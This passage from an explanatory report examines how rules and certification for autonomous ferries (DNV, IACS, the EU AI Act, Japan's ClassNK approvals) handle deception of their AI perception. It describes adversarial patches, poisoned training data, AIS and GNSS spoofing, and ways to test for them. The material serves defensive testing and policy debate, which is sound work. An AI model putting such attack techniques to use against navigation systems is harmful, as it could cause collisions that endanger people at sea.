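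Flag and coastal states make the final decision on whether a ship may sail, even if it has a class notation, according to *DNV launches family of class notations on autonomous shipping*, a DNV announcement reprinted by IIMS, a marine surveyors' institute. Whether a particular ferry must undergo an attack test therefore depends on its risk assessment and on the authority that approves it.

DNV's recommended practice for AI-enabled systems deals more directly with the AI. The developer makes claims about the system and supports each with evidence. A claim that a detector resists adversarial patches would need results from tests with such patches. The practice is voluntary unless a contract or an authority requires it.

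UR E26 and E27 carry more legal weight. They come from IACS, the association of the major classification societies, whose members write them into their own rules. They apply to ships contracted for construction from 1 July 2024. UR E26 covers the whole ship, and its goals are to identify and protect equipment and to detect, respond to and recover from incidents. UR E27 covers individual systems, which need functions such as user authentication, protection against malicious code and event logs. Neither is mandatory for a ferry that sails only within one country. The MASS Code refers to both, but only in a footnote to its chapter on connectivity.

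### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to addressing deception than these cyber requirements do. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, protection against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to cause errors, which clearly include adversarial patches.

But these duties do not apply directly to AI that is part of marine equipment. The Act lists the EU's Marine Equipment Directive among the sector laws, like those for aviation and cars, that keep their own approval systems. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards under the directive. A future standard for navigation software could therefore include attack tests, but the Act doesn't impose them on manufacturers in the meantime.

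The directive applies only to EU-flagged ships, and only to equipment that international conventions require the flag state to approve, such as radar and AIS transponders. A neural detector on a small domestic ferry probably falls outside it, so the national maritime authority would decide what evidence the operator must provide.

### What Japan examined

Japan has gone further than most countries in certifying autonomous ships for commercial service. It has approved the Olympia Dream Seto and the Hokuren Maru No. 2, a 173-metre ship that carries trucks loaded with milk and farm produce between Hokkaido and the port of Hitachi. The Japanese classification society ClassNK certified the Hokuren Maru No. 2 on 27 January 2026, and the ship passed the transport ministry's inspection on 9 February, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation*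 (2026).

The route is demanding, with many fishing boats, rough seas and fog. In its first tests, in October 2023, the navigation system achieved an average "operational rate" of 96 per cent. If this is the share of time that the system was steering, the crew took over for about an hour a day. The rate does not measure how many boats the system missed or how well it would resist an attack. The developers improved the system and tested it again before certification.

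ClassNK's 2020 guidelines cover technical, operational and human factors as well as documentation, according to iTrust, SUTD (2023), a guide to cyber security on autonomous ships. The published accounts of the two certified ships do not specify which hazards ClassNK and the ministry examined, or whether anyone tried to deceive the sensors. The inspectors may have run such tests confidentially. The certificates are evidence that the ships met Japan's requirements for autonomous operation, but they give outsiders hardly any evidence of how the ships would respond to a false AIS contact or an adversarial patch.

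### Why network security is not enough

iTrust, a cyber-security research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, wrote its guide for ships that people control remotely with nobody aboard. It has no legal force, and its terms of use limit it to reference at the reader's own risk. The researchers compared ten earlier guidelines, including those from DNV and ClassNK, and found too little analysis of the cyber risks to individual systems on a ship.

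iTrust, SUTD divides the autonomous navigation system into situational awareness, route planning, collision avoidance and weather monitoring. Attackers could blind this system or feed it false information, and an error in one part can spread to the others. The guide also warns that some of the AI models on board are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. For autonomous ships in general, it recommends several layers of protection, security built in from the design stage, staff training, backups for certain critical systems and regular checks against a list.

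Most of these controls are ordinary cyber security. Access control limits who can log in and change the software. Network separation keeps a passenger Wi-Fi network, for example, away from the steering computers. Other measures check that data come from an authorised device and that nobody has altered them on the way. An image of a boat with an adversarial patch passes all these checks because it comes from the right camera, travels over a protected network and reaches unaltered software, but the patch still causes the detector to miss the boat.

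| Attack | What ordinary cyber security can do | How to test what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels between camera and detector | Keep intruders off the data link | Try to reach the link, then alter test images |
| Poisoned training images | Protect the developer's own files, but not a public dataset | Inspect the data and search the model for triggers |
| Printed patch | Keep the model secret, which makes a patch harder to compute | Sail past printed patches and plain panels |
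| False AIS messages by radio | Very little, because the receiver has to accept messages from strangers | Add false ships to the AIS data |
| GNSS spoofing by radio | Very little, because the signal arrives through the antenna | Shift the position slowly in a simulator |

Keeping the model secret takes little effort and is useful, because patches worked much less well in Reifschneider's tests when the attacker had to use a different kind of model. But an attacker who needs to hide one boat only once may accept a low chance of success.

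A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into the computers, can therefore find no problems even if a printed panel would fool the ferry's detector. A detector that resists such panels is still of little use if an intruder can delete its output, so an operator needs to test both the computers and the detector. RED-AI, the Plymouth framework, is one possible starting point for the detector tests.

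### The case for requiring tests now

Design decisions made today will last for decades. If a mandatory code comes into force in 2032 or 2036, ferries built before then will already have their sensors and fusion software. Changing a rule that lets the camera overrule the radar is much cheaper during design than after approval. Early tests would also give IMO results to use when it writes the binding rules.

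According to the iTrust guide, the remotely controlled ships it covers cannot detect when their autonomy is failing, so people ashore have to keep watching for problems. If an attack hides a kayak from the detection system, they get no alarm, and on a small ferry they may have only a few seconds to react.

Sea tests need not be very large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a pattern hides a boat in fewer than 5 per cent of passes, the ferry must detect the boat in time on 59 independent passes in a row, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. At ten minutes a pass, this takes about ten hours. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 299 passes, or about 50 hours. These figures apply to one pattern in one set of conditions, so a thorough programme would take longer.

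### The case for waiting

Passing a security test would show only that the ferry withstood the attacks the testers chose. Someone may compute a more effective adversarial patch the following month. Authorities also have no agreed method for comparing two ferries. A certificate based on an arbitrary test could make operators overconfident.

Ordinary failures are probably a greater danger than attacks at present. No attack on the perception systems of ferries now in service is publicly known, and an operator with a limited budget may save more people by improving the detection of small boats in poor light. The iTrust guide cites figures from the security company Naval Dome, according to which attacks on operational technology rose from 50 in 2017 to 310 in 2019. That is an increase of 520 per cent, although the guide gives it as 900 per cent. These totals do not show that anyone manipulated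 what a ship's sensors detected.

Some IMO delegations also warned against creating unintended barriers while the technology is still developing. Others noted that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee autonomous ships. A compulsory attack test would add to the work of authorities that may have nobody qualified to judge the results.

Supporters of waiting can also point to the MASS Code's provisions on human control. Under the Code, every ship should have a human master, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over, and the master should be aboard whenever other people are. A country that applied the last recommendation to passenger ferries would prevent an operator such as Estelle's from moving all supervision ashore.

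This argument is convincing for slow ferries with an attentive operator at the controls, but much less so when one person supervises several vessels from shore. An authority could reasonably approve the first group on reliability tests alone and require attack tests for the second.

Security testing could also start with a simpler test that assumes the attack has already worked. In a simulator, and then on the water with a soft dummy in place of a kayak, engineers would delete the camera's detections of one boat and check whether the ferry still stopped in time. They could repeat the test with false contacts and a slowly drifting position. They would not need to design an adversarial patch, and the results would still hold when better patches appeared. The test would show which single deception is enough to cause a collision, though not how likely an attack is to succeed.
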